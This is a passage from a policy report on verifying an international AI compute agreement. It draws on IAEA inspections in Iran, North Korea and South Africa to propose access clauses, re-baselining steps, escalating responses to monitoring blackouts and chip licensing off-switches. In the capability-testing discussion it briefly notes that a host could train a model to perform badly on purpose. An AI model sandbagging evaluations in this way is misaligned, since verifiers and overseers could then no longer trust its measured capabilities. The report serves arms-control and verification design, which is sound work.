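A special report is a small burden for an honest state. The duty to send one is clear, so a refusal is easy to prove. The report also gives inspectors something to check when they return. The IAEA has repeatedly asked Iran for one, and Iran agreed in Cairo to provide the information.

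The North Korean case shows the limits of special inspections. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two suspected nuclear waste sites, where the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really made. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the treaty. In its published reports on Iran since June 2025, the agency has asked for ordinary access and special reports but has not invoked a special inspection. Requesting one would add little, because Iran already refuses inspections that it is plainly bound to accept.

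The finding that the agency cannot verify non-diversion is the most useful of the four in a blackout. The board does not have to prove that anyone diverted material, only that the inspectors cannot do their work, which a host that bars them can hardly deny. An AI agreement should also allow a finding that the verifier cannot confirm compliance, separate from any finding of a violation.

The weakness is the delay that can follow. The board made this finding, along with the one on non-compliance, on 12 June 2025, but did not vote to report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, 454 days later. The four Western powers described the delay as patience. Twenty-three countries voted in favour of the report, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the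 UN Security Council* (2026).

After the IAEA's previous report on Iran to the UN Security Council, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that this is unlikely to happen again because Russia and China oppose the new report and can veto any action. In October, Grossi used a Council meeting to urge Iran to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but Iran has not granted it.

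### What outsiders can still see

The agency has mostly relied on commercial satellite images of the bombed sites. In early February 2026 the images showed vehicles regularly driving around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency cited the vehicles when it asked to inspect the tunnels. Supporting inspection requests is probably the best use of such images, because they give the verifier a specific place and a reason to visit.

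The images could not show what the vehicles carried. The uranium enriched to 60 per cent would fit in a few dozen cylinders about the size of a diver's air tank, so almost any van could have moved some of it. The vehicles may equally have been bringing soil to block the entrances against another attack. The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow, but said it could not confirm the nature or purpose of the work without access.

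Signs of inactivity are just as hard to interpret. In June a diplomatic source said that the agency had seen "no more movement" at Isfahan and Natanz since the February attacks, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. The uranium may still be in the tunnels, or Iran may have moved it earlier.

Outside analysts can go further than the agency because they don't have to defend their published judgements as safeguards conclusions. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places the enrichment plant that Iran first declared in 2025 inside the Isfahan tunnels, and names another tunnel complex, Pickaxe Mountain, as a possible site for rebuilding the centrifuge programme. Diplomats also believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly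 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency still says it does not know the plant's exact location.

Outside observers can miss a large project inside a building once inspectors lose access. In November 2010, North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges, installed in a building that IAEA inspectors had been able to enter until April 2009. Outside analysts had not identified the plant, even though Yongbyon was one of the most closely photographed sites in the world.

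Old figures can also be mistaken for current ones. News reports often say that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms, but that is an estimate for 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it and worked out the rest from operating records. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says that the agency cannot give any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. A verifier of AI chips should print the date of the last check beside every figure it publishes.

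### A state withdraws, a firm objects, a site is bombed

A state that leaves an AI agreement, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, may do so lawfully. The verifier keeps its hashes and location logs, but the host keeps the traffic needed to check the hashes and no longer has to show it. The notice period is therefore the verifier's last chance to check past activity. If the monitors stay on throughout, the verifier can count the chips and make a final round of random challenges. Each new notice should restart the full notice period, so that a state cannot count days from an earlier notice, as North Korea did.

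A firm may object that inspectors would see model weights, customers' data or military work, and may even get a court order to keep them out. But the firm's government signed the agreement, and under the law of treaties a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. For the same reason, Iran's law of July 2025, which suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, does not excuse Iran from its safeguards obligations.

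Hosts should be able to limit how inspectors look in order to protect trade secrets, but not refuse them access. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, lets a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and have inspectors choose rooms at random. The same measures would work in a server hall, where inspectors mainly need to count chips, check seals and follow cables. The host would have more reason to worry about what inspectors carry out, because they can return papers taken from a nuclear site like Fordow, but returning a copied file doesn't ensure that no other copies remain.

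After an attack, the host will not want to tell a possible attacker where its surviving chips are. The verifier can still use the timed location check, which places a chip only to within a few hundred kilometres. This is precise enough to show that the chip has not left a large country, but too imprecise to aim a missile. The host can also record the chips' new locations and send the verifier only a hash commitment. When it is safe, the host reveals the list, and the verifier can use the hash to check that nobody has changed it since.

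The host's list of chip locations must include a long random number so that the verifier can't hash every plausible address until one matches. The commitment proves when the host wrote the list, but the list could be false or soon out of date. The host would have to send a new commitment after every move, and inspectors would later compare the lists with transport records and the chips themselves. Iran could have made the same kind of commitment about its "special measures" in June 2025 without telling anyone where the uranium was.

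If a host cannot admit inspectors, another option is for it to switch the site off, and the grid company's meters would show whether it had. Nuclear inspectors lack this option because uranium remains usable while nobody is watching it, whereas a chip computes nothing without power.

### Draft access clauses

The cases above suggest clauses along these lines:

1. Danger may delay an inspection. It does not suspend the host's duty to admit inspectors, and neither does a domestic law, a court order or a contract.
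2. Within 72 hours of any loss of access, the host reports the location and condition of all affected chips. Where a location would help an attacker, the host may send a hash commitment instead, and must send a new one within 24 hours of every move.
3. While inspectors cannot enter a site, its chips stay switched off, and the verifier receives readings from a meter outside the site. The host may keep chips running for essential services if the remaining monitors cover them.
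4. A safety panel with one member from the host, one from the verifier and a neutral chair meets within five days of an attack. It sets a date for inspectors to enter each site, or lists what must change first, and reviews every closed site each fortnight.
5. If the host's own staff or vehicles are working at a site, the panel treats it as safe for inspectors, except for emergency crews in the first seven days.
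6. No party may attack a declared site. If anyone does, the verifier publishes a statement within 24 hours that gives the place and date, and names the attacker if it is known.
7. The verifier uses its data only to check compliance and logs everyone who sees it. No party may seek that data for intelligence or military purposes. A suspected leak entitles the host to an inquiry and to replacement staff, but not to close a site.
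8. Host and verifier jointly check everything that inspectors bring in and take out. The host may reject individual inspectors, but enough must always remain accredited to carry out the full schedule.
9. If a firm objects to an inspection, its government has ten days to agree on protective measures. After that, inspectors enter under a standard set of measures fixed in the agreement.
10. A state that withdraws gives six months' notice, starting afresh each time. Monitors and inspections continue until the last day, and the state remains answerable for earlier breaches.

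The fifth clause would probably have made the most difference in Iran. Iran called the Karaj workshop too sensitive to visit when it was already making parts again, and called inspections impracticable when vehicles were driving to the Isfahan tunnels. The clause would have settled both arguments about safety, but not the one about secrecy.

The sixth has a precedent in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of those installations every January since 1992, through several military crises. The lists could help an attacker choose targets, but both countries have so far judged the promise worth more than secrecy. It helps that both can retaliate, as the United States and China could.

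The third clause is the most likely to fail. A country under attack will want its AI systems for its defence, and may refuse to switch off its surviving chips. There would then be great pressure to widen the exception for essential services. A host with several sites could more easily accept the rule if it applied only to the sites that inspectors could not reach.

The safety and data clauses both depend on the verifier being separate from the host's enemies. In Iran's case, the United States bombed the sites, offered the reward for information, and then helped draft the resolution that reported Iran for refusing inspections. These actions make Iran's refusal much easier to defend, though they don't remove its obligations. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be the other's most likely attacker and its main verifier. The neutral chair of the safety panel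 would therefore need the power to set an entry date alone, and the list of hidden locations would have to go to a body that neither government controls.

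## Re-baselining after access returns

Inspectors who regain access to a site have lost continuity of knowledge, because nobody they trust was watching it while they were out. They have to re-baseline, which means establishing a new verified inventory. The closest precedents are South Africa and North Korea in the early 1990s, where the IAEA built a first baseline after both countries had run nuclear plants for years without full inspection.

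### The nuclear procedure

Re-baselining starts with a declaration. A state with a new safeguards agreement sends an initial report listing all its nuclear material, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. A state that already has an agreement sends a special report instead. Iran has not yet submitted the special report it is required to send, and the IAEA has also asked it for updated design information on the bombed plants. Even a declaration that inspectors distrust is useful, because it gives them a fixed claim to test.

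Ad hoc inspections come next. Inspectors use them to check the initial report and any changes since, before the state and the agency have agreed on a routine for each plant. Agreeing on these routines can take years. South Africa's agreement took effect in September 1991, and two years later it had routines in force for six facilities and was still negotiating them for eight more.

During these visits inspectors count, weigh and sample the material, as they would in any inventory check. They also go through old operating records to see whether the plants could have produced what the state has declared. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles can remain for years despite cleaning. They can show that a plant enriched uranium further than its operator admits, but they are little help in estimating how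 much it made.

The agency then judges whether the declaration is correct and complete. Inspectors can check correctness by measurement, to within measurement error. They cannot weigh material that nobody has shown them, so they can judge completeness only by looking for contradictions between the declaration, the records and the samples.

### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa sent its initial report on 30 October 1991, and ad hoc inspections began the next month. By September 1993 the IAEA had made 22 inspection trips and more than 150 inspections of individual sites, according to the agency's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

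A separate team of senior officials had to judge completeness. South Africa first offered it the operating records of a closed pilot plant that had made highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team considered these insufficient and also obtained the accounts of a second enrichment plant, a history of imports, and the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. It was lucky that these records existed, because the safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years. Many went back to the mid-1970s.

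The team then compared the uranium-235 that had gone into each enrichment plant with what had come out:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

Neither plant's uranium accounts balanced. A likely reason was that the operators had measured the valuable enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for checking their measurements of the depleted uranium left over. Depleted uranium makes up most of what leaves an enrichment plant, so small measurement errors matter. If a plant has produced 400 tonnes of it, an error of a hundredth of a percentage point in its uranium-235 content puts the account off by 40 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than one significant quantity.

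The electricity records and other operating data agreed with each other and with the declared output. After making four more visits and examining many thousands of records, including technical reports on chemical losses specific to the pilot plant, the team had greatly reduced that plant's discrepancy and found the declared amount of highly enriched uranium consistent with what the plant could have made. The discrepancy at the second plant was still unresolved in September 1993. The team had given it lower priority because that plant made only low-enriched uranium.

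The team had already reported in September 1992 that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Workers had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the civilian authority ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. So the inventory was probably complete, but the inspectors had missed the most important part of its history. They had even taken samples at Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence of nuclear tests. There had been no tests, but South Africa had dug two test shafts at the site by 1977.

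South Africa is an encouraging case, but its government was unusually cooperative. It had given up the weapons, wanted the agency's approval and opened every site the team asked to see. After the announcement, the team audited the transfers of weapons-grade uranium, interviewed the programme's main staff and checked the serial numbers of surviving weapon parts against the log books. This work would have been harder if the government had still had something to hide.

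### North Korea, 1992

In its initial report in May 1992, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and took wipe samples from equipment in the plant.

Laboratories can tell when somebody separated a batch of plutonium from spent fuel. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years, and separation removes the americium that has built up by then. If r is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation, in years, is approximately:

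t = (14.3 ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + r)

In mid-1992, plutonium from a 1990 campaign should have had an r of about 0.10, compared with about 0.16 for plutonium separated in 1989 and 0.05 for plutonium separated in 1991. The samples pointed to separations in all three years. The mix of isotopes in the waste also did not match the declared plutonium, which suggested that North Korea had made more than it had shown.

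The samples could not show how much more plutonium North Korea had separated. American intelligence agencies came to believe it might be enough for one or two bombs, but it could also have been much less. Inspectors were barred from the two suspected waste sites, but the radioactivity of the reactor's fuel could still have shown whether North Korea had secretly replaced the fuel in 1989. In the spring of 1994 North Korea destroyed that evidence by unloading the fuel without letting inspectors select and set aside the rods they needed. A deal with the United States that October postponed the question, which remains unanswered.

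The inspectors therefore disproved the declaration within months, using tiny samples, but after more than thirty years they still cannot replace it with a true one. An AI verifier could easily find itself likewise able to show that a host's account of a blackout is false but unable to establish what the host did. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the American national laboratory PNNL, presents North Korea, South Africa and Iraq as the cases that led to the Additional Protocol.

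### What inspectors could recover in Iran

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, when the bombing began. All but 834.4 kilograms was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process: 2,391.1 kilograms enriched up to 2 per cent, 6,024.4 up to 5 per cent, 184.1 up to 20 per cent and 440.9 up to 60 per cent. The IAEA based the estimate on information from Iran, inspections up to 12 June and calculations from the plants' past output.

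The most dangerous material is among the best-measured parts of the estimate. Inspectors had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms, and those 8 contain less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. Tariq Rauf, the agency's former head of verification policy, writes for the Arms Control Association that the agency also has an accurate count of the tagged storage cylinders, by quantity and enrichment level. If Iran presented the cylinders, inspectors could match the tags, weigh the contents and measure the enrichment.

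The bombing could still make the result inconclusive. Rauf expects unexploded munitions, chemical hazards and uranium scattered in the rubble, and suggests that IAEA teams help Iran to recover and sort the material in phases. If a tenth of the 60 per cent material has leaked or burned, inspectors would find about 26 kilograms of uranium-235 missing, slightly more than one significant quantity. They could not tell from the total alone whether it was in the soil or in a secret workshop, and would have to search the rubble for it.

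The agency is much more pessimistic about centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. In November 2022, five months after Iran had the monitoring equipment removed, the IAEA said it would try to catch up by comparing the sealed camera recordings with Iran's declarations, collecting all the related records and checking those with extra inspections. It expected "considerable challenges" in covering the five months without cameras, and said that a new baseline would take a long time and remain uncertain. By September 2025 it had concluded that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of these items at all.

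Uranium is different because inspectors had already measured it, and the total amount of uranium-235 changes only if Iran loses some or adds more. Iran makes centrifuges from metal and carbon fibre, heavy water from ordinary water, and ore concentrate from rock, and inspectors have no verified stock of any of these raw materials to subtract from. They can count every centrifuge Iran shows them, but they can't tell from the count whether a workshop made a thousand more that remain hidden. The new cameras at Karaj don't cover the months before they were installed, and the IAEA (2022) wrote that it was not certain the workshop had made nothing in that time.

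The lost knowledge also makes the uranium figure less reliable. Even if inspectors found all 9,874.9 kilograms, Iran might still have enriched other uranium, made from undeclared ore concentrate, in centrifuges nobody had counted.

AI chips are much easier for a verifier to account for than centrifuges because most hosts buy them from a few foreign companies, so outside records show how many exist. A host that designs and makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, is closer to Iran, which makes its own centrifuge rotors.

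### Re-baselining AI: the chips

Nobody has re-baselined an AI data centre. A procedure adapted from the nuclear one would begin with the host declaring its chips, its models and everything it ran during the gap. This declaration should be submitted before inspectors arrive, so that the host can't tailor it to their findings, with hash commitments in place of any secret parts. Eight steps would follow, described here for the example site with 100,000 H100 chips.

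The first step is a chip census. Inspectors compare the host's list with the manufacturer's sales and serial records, then check a random sample of chips in the racks. Because labels are easy to forge, they also have each sampled chip sign a random number with its secret key. Under the formula nuclear inspectors use to sample cans of uranium, checking 230 of 100,000 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting that 1,000 are missing. Detecting 100 missing chips with the same probability requires checking 2,277.

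A census proves that the declared chips are still there, but it is less good at finding undeclared ones, because sales records name only the first buyer and chips change hands. Broken chips are another source of error. If 3 per cent failed each year, an 18-month gap would leave 4,500 replaced chips to explain. If those chips were in fact working H100s, they could do 10^25 FLOP in about 51 days. Hosts should therefore have to keep failed chips until an inspector has seen them.

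Next, inspectors look for swapped or altered hardware. They can weigh and X-ray circuit boards, test whether chips run faster than their model should, and cut a few open to compare them with a reference. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design files as an open research problem. Sampling is also likely to catch only widespread changes. Cutting open 59 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of finding an alteration that affects one chip in twenty, but only a 6 per cent chance if it affects one in a thousand. This step matters more for verifying future activity than past activity, because altered chips could produce false readings on every monitor the verifier installs afterwards.

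Part of the third step, reinstalling the monitors, should come before the other two. If inspectors count one hall while the next is unwatched, the host can move the counted racks into the next hall to be counted again. Inspectors therefore need to put up temporary seals and cameras on the first day, then install the permanent taps and meters once they trust the chips. The verifier should bring new devices and keep the old ones as evidence. The new monitors will show when the gap ended, but not what happened during it.

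### Checking the records

The fourth step is to challenge data that the host committed before the gap. About 300 random challenges would give a 95 per cent chance of exposing a host that had falsified 1 per cent of its records. The test shows which models the host had and how far it had trained them when monitoring stopped, but not what it did afterwards. The results establish an opening balance, much as the estimate of 13 June 2025 does for Iran.

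If the host says it spent the gap on a permitted training run, the verifier can test that claim by repeating parts of the run. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. The verifier picks some checkpoints at random, trains from each to the next using the declared code and data, and compares the results with the host's. If a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP left 1,000 checkpoints and the host had invented a tenth of the segments between them, repeating 30 segments would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the host. Those 30 segments would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s about 35 days.

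Small differences between reruns are normal, which gives a dishonest host some room to cheat. Baker and colleagues also call for tests to detect code and data designed to fool partial re-running. The larger problem is that a correct rerun shows that somebody did the declared work, but not when. A host could have done it before the gap and kept the result as an alibi, leaving its chips free for something else during the gap.

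During a blackout, an honest host can create evidence of when it did its declared training. Some public bodies publish unpredictable random numbers at fixed times. Each day, the host could use that day's number to set the order of its training data, then publish a hash of the evening's checkpoint. This would show that it did the day's training after the number came out and before it published the hash. The method needs no working monitor, only somewhere to publish the hash. The host might still have done the declared run on chips the verifier doesn't know about, so the evidence is only as reliable as the verifier's chip census.

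### Looking for a hidden model

In the sixth step, an inventory of models, the host lists every model it holds and inspectors search the site's storage for others. Inspectors can confirm that the listed models match the declared training, but finding an unlisted one is much harder. The host's traffic archive alone could fill 45,000 hard drives, and if one drive held a hidden model, checking 450 at random would give a 1 per cent chance of picking that drive. Even reading every drive would not rule out a hidden model, because an encrypted model looks just like encrypted customer records.

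Interviews can cover places that inspectors can't search. Baker and colleagues think inconsistencies between accounts might reveal violations, but that the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie. It also depends on the number of accomplices. If each person who knew about a secret run had a 5 per cent chance of giving it away, independently of the others, interviewing 50 of them would expose it 92 per cent of the time, and interviewing 10 would expose it 40 per cent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because a host can coach its staff together.

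The last step is to test the host's models for unexplained jumps in capability. Suppose the host declared 2 × 10^25 FLOP of computing during the gap, but its newest model performs like one that took 10^26. Hidden training could explain the fivefold difference, and so could training on the answers of a stronger, hidden model. After a one-month gap, the difference would be strong grounds for suspicion. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate the draft treaty cites, 18 months of ordinary progress would also account for a factor of about five. The test is therefore weaker after long gaps, when the verifier needs it most. It also covers only models that the host submits, and the host could train a model to do badly on purpose.

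### Why nobody can rule out copied weights

Even if all eight steps succeed, someone could still have a copy of a forbidden model stored elsewhere. Unlike stealing uranium, copying a file leaves nothing missing. To prove that no copy exists, the verifier would have to search every storage device that anyone could have reached during the gap, including those in other countries.

Wiping the machines' memory with the method Amodo Design has tested narrows the problem, but it doesn't address disks already taken off site. Inspectors should finish their inventory before wiping so that they don't erase evidence.

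The IAEA has faced a milder version of this problem. South Africa's weapon designs could also be copied, and no inspector could prove that nobody had kept a copy. The agency asked South Africa to destroy the remaining drawings and sensitive parts so thoroughly that rebuilding a part from the remains would be no quicker than starting again. It could accept the uncertainty about designs because it was guarding the highly enriched uranium, without which a design is useless. An AI verifier can guard chips in the same way, but the comparison is imperfect because 1,000 H100s are enough to run a very large model for many users.

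### Living with the uncertainty

One response is to apply a margin, where the verifier assumes that the host used all the computing it can't explain and subtracts that amount from what the host may do next. If the limit on a training run is 10^26 FLOP and 3.4 × 10^25 remains unexplained, the host's next run may use no more than 6.6 × 10^25. This is simple and gives hosts a reason to keep good records, but it works only after short gaps. An eighteen-month gap at the example site would leave about 23 times the limit unexplained. A margin also doesn't help with a banned model that already exists, because using it takes so little computing.

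A probation period is better suited to long gaps. For a fixed time, the host accepts more inspections, more frequent reports and more random challenges. These would make it hard for a host with a secret model to train it further or run it at scale. Probation can end when the model is no longer ahead of what others can lawfully build, which Parshall's estimate for secret training runs would put at about two years. An agreement that slows AI progress more than Parshall assumes would need a longer probation, because a secret model would stay ahead for longer.

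South Africa shows how long full confidence can take. Abdul Samad Minty, its governor on the IAEA's board, said the agency needed nearly 18 years to conclude, in its report for 2010, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. Part of the delay was legal, because that conclusion depends on the Additional Protocol, which did not exist until 1997. No AI company would accept 18 years of probation, and its chips would be scrapped long before the period ended.

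The remaining option is for the verifier to certify only what it has checked. It might state that since 1 March the declared chips at a site have done only declared work, that it has no finding for February, and that it can't rule out that copies exist of models trained that month. The IAEA already separates its conclusions in this way. For some countries it concludes only that declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and for others that all nuclear material does.

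The narrower assurance should come first because it is true on the day the inspectors finish and does not depend on forecasts of AI progress. Governments can add a margin where the rule limits training, and probation where they fear a hidden model. Hosts will dislike a certificate with a permanent gap and may argue that it treats them as guilty. The certificate must describe the gap in the verifier's knowledge without implying that the host caused it, and should use the same wording for every host with a gap of the same length.

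## Agreed responses to a blackout

A gap in the verifier's certificate will start a dispute over how the host must make up for it, unless governments have agreed on that beforehand. After a blackout, the host will want the mildest response and its rivals may want the harshest. They are more likely to agree on fair terms while neither side knows whose monitors will fail first.

### The deterrence condition

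A host that weighs costs and benefits will obey the rules if:

p × C > G

Here p is the chance that the verifier catches a violation, C is what the host then loses, and G is what it gains by cheating. If G is 10 and C is 50, any chance of detection above 20 per cent is enough to deter cheating.

A blackout weakens this condition. The verifier will notice almost every blackout, but the host loses C only if somebody can show that it used the gap to cheat. If that happens one time in ten, the expected loss is 5 and the host is better off cheating.

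Raising C above 100 would restore deterrence in theory, but governments hesitate to impose a huge penalty on evidence they doubt. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings with a partial penalty, or with a penalty applied only with some probability, so that a host can't build a large violation out of many ambiguous ones. Suppose the host lost 6 for every unexplained blackout. A cheat would then expect to lose 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4, slightly more than it gains. An honest host with a 2 per cent chance of an outage each year would lose an average of 0.12 a year.

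A response can also reduce G. If the chips stop before they could have finished a forbidden run, the host gains little from the blackout, and proving who caused it matters much less. Baker and colleagues reserve such pauses for extreme cases because of the cost. I would make them routine for blackouts, since they protect other governments without anyone having to accuse the host.

### A ladder measured in computing

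Responses can escalate with the share of M that the unmonitored chips could have used, where M is the amount of hidden computing that the parties will leave unexplained. That share depends on both the number of chips and the length of the blackout. Steps based on days alone would be too strict for small sites and too lax for large ones. The table assumes an M of 10^25 FLOP and H100 chips at 50 per cent utilisation.

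| Step | Deadline or trigger | Site with 100,000 chips | One hall with 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | One day, or the repair deadline if sooner | 19 hours | 1 day |
| Repair | Chips could have done a third of M | 19 hours | 3.9 days |
| Admit inspectors | Three days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Idle the affected chips | Chips could have done two-thirds of M | 37 hours | 7.7 days |
| Procedural breach | Host fails to notify, admit inspectors or idle the chips | Same day | Same day |
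| Presumed violation | Unmonitored chips run until they could have done all of M | 56 hours | 11.6 days |

At the large site, the chips stop before the inspectors arrive. Missing the repair deadline is not a breach, because spare parts can be late through no fault of the host, but the host must then stop its chips on time. A host that idles its chips but still bars inspectors on day 30, without the safety panel's permission, would also be presumed to be in violation. It could rebut this with evidence such as electricity records.

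When monitoring resumes, the chips restart, but the computing they could have done during the blackout stays on the host's running total. American power plants that trade pollution permits follow a similar rule. When a smokestack monitor fails, the operator must fill in the missing hours with estimates, even if nobody proves that the operator broke the monitor. The estimates are higher for longer outages and less reliable monitors. If a monitor works less than 80 per cent of the time, the plant must assume the maximum possible emissions for the missing hours.

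The steps should take effect without a vote. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an executive council, initially the United States and China, that would decide by consensus. Each member could veto decisions of the technical body that orders chips to be turned off, so a host on the council could block action against itself. The draft treaty also gives a government five days to explain a suspicious event, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but the site with 100,000 H100s could do 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in those five days.

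### A three-day and a thirty-day outage

Suppose a faulty switch cuts off the monitors in one hall for three days. The host reports the fault the same day and fits a new switch as the inspectors arrive. The chips could have done 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, about a quarter of M. The verifier adds that amount to the running total, and no chips have to stop.

If the same fault affects the whole site, the chips stop after 37 hours and stay off for 35. At the H100 rental price that Baker and colleagues use, $2 per chip-hour, the host loses about $7 million. It could have hidden at most 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 1.3 × 10^25 if the chips had kept running.

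In a thirty-day outage, the hall stops on the eighth day, and the host loses about $21 million. If the whole site is affected, the host loses about $137 million. In both cases the hidden computing cannot exceed two-thirds of M, and the host is not in breach. If the host instead keeps the whole site running, it is in breach after 37 hours and faces the presumption after 56 hours. By day 30 its chips could have done 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a complete training run above California's threshold.

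These losses are a good reason to buy spare switches and a second data line, but they also give a rival a reason to cut the first line.

At a site with 100,000 Rubin chips computing in 16-bit numbers, the repair deadline would come in less than five hours and the order to idle in about nine. A government could hardly confirm the outage, contact the host and check the meters in that time, so chips at the fastest sites would have to stop automatically.

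### Chips that stop when monitoring stops

AI chips today keep running when a monitor beside them fails. The draft treaty would require the host to switch them off whenever the verifier could not be sure what they were doing, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The treaty cites a similar rule for American meat producers, who may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. A host determined to cheat could ignore the requirement, so some researchers want chips that stop on their own.

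*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences, digitally signed permissions that each allow a chip a set amount of computing. When a licence runs out, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator gets another. If the verifier issued licences only while it was receiving monitoring data, a blackout would stop or slow the chips once their current licences ran out, without anyone sending an order.

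*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block controls a function the chip can't do without, such as routing data. The block generates a random number, which the operator sends to the authoriser, and the authoriser returns a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the licence's signature and adds to its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation it performs, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of an H100.

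Licences that allow a fixed number of operations are well suited to limiting hidden computing. If they let each of 100,000 chips do 10^20 FLOP, the site could do at most 10^25 FLOP after new licences stopped coming, however fast the chips were. Licences would also help with chips that a host reports as destroyed or lost. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a government could make chips "go missing" in a way it could plausibly deny. An authoriser could refuse to license those chips, and they would then be useless in a secret data centre if the locks held.

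No AI chip on sale is publicly known to stop working when a treaty verifier can no longer monitor it. The quickest way to add this ability would be the firmware update described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), which estimates that existing chips with certain common security features could support licensing within a year. Petrie's circuits are harder to attack than firmware but could go only into new chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would include licensing in a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", but acknowledges that many of the hardware mechanisms are not ready to deploy.

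### The case against an off-switch

An off-switch can accidentally stop legitimate work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore a broken connection or fetch new licences by satellite link or courier. Licences that long conflict with a strict limit on hidden computing. An allowance of 10^20 FLOP would last an H100 2.3 days but a Rubin chip only 14 hours. A chip's allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a site that lost power and its data lines in the same storm could not restart until somebody delivered new licences.

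Aarne and Petrie propose a gentler failure mode, in which a chip without current authorisation falls back to a basic set of permitted work. The chip might still run small jobs and models that the parties had already approved. Hospitals and banks could then keep their AI services through a blackout. Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be very hard to build into early versions.

The second objection is coercion. Whoever controls the signing keys can threaten to shut down another country's AI industry, so several governments could hold them jointly. Aarne and Petrie show how hard it is to choose the number of signatures needed to renew an authorisation. If three powers hold keys and two must sign, any two can coerce the third by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, a state can secretly renew its own chips under rules the others have replaced. Petrie would also build the authoriser's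 public key permanently into the chip, so if a state left the agreement, only the remaining members could unlock its chips.

China has already objected to the idea. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied having such access, and a few days later its security chief, David Reber, wrote that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors.

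The bill that alarmed Beijing is about location, and a chip can answer a location check without containing an off-switch. But the dispute has made Nvidia reluctant to discuss location checks or off-switches. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia's representatives never put in writing what they told Representative Foster about tracking. China would be even less likely to accept an off-switch designed by an American company, unless Chinese engineers could examine the design and the Chinese government held one of the keys.

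Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which a few of the host's own chips would approve licences. The verifier would watch all communication with those chips but could not block approvals. This removes the threat of coercion, but it gives little protection in a blackout, because the host could keep approving licences when the verifier could no longer watch.

Aarne and Petrie also doubt that chips which enforce the rules make an agreement more stable. In their model, two powers keep to an agreement as long as:

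V × (1 − r) × w < 1

Suppose winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe for both sides. The agreement then holds while whoever breaks it first has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If chips only report, the other side can restart its own programme as soon as it detects cheating, which keeps that chance near 50 per cent. If chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly broken the locks can race ahead while its rival's chips are still locked.

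That is a good argument against locks that only a new agreement can remove. It is a weaker argument for letting chips keep running in a blackout, because it relies on quick detection, which a blackout prevents. The case for automatic stopping is strongest at the largest sites, where a few hours matter, and weak at small ones, where there is time to send an inspector.

### What escalation achieved with Iran

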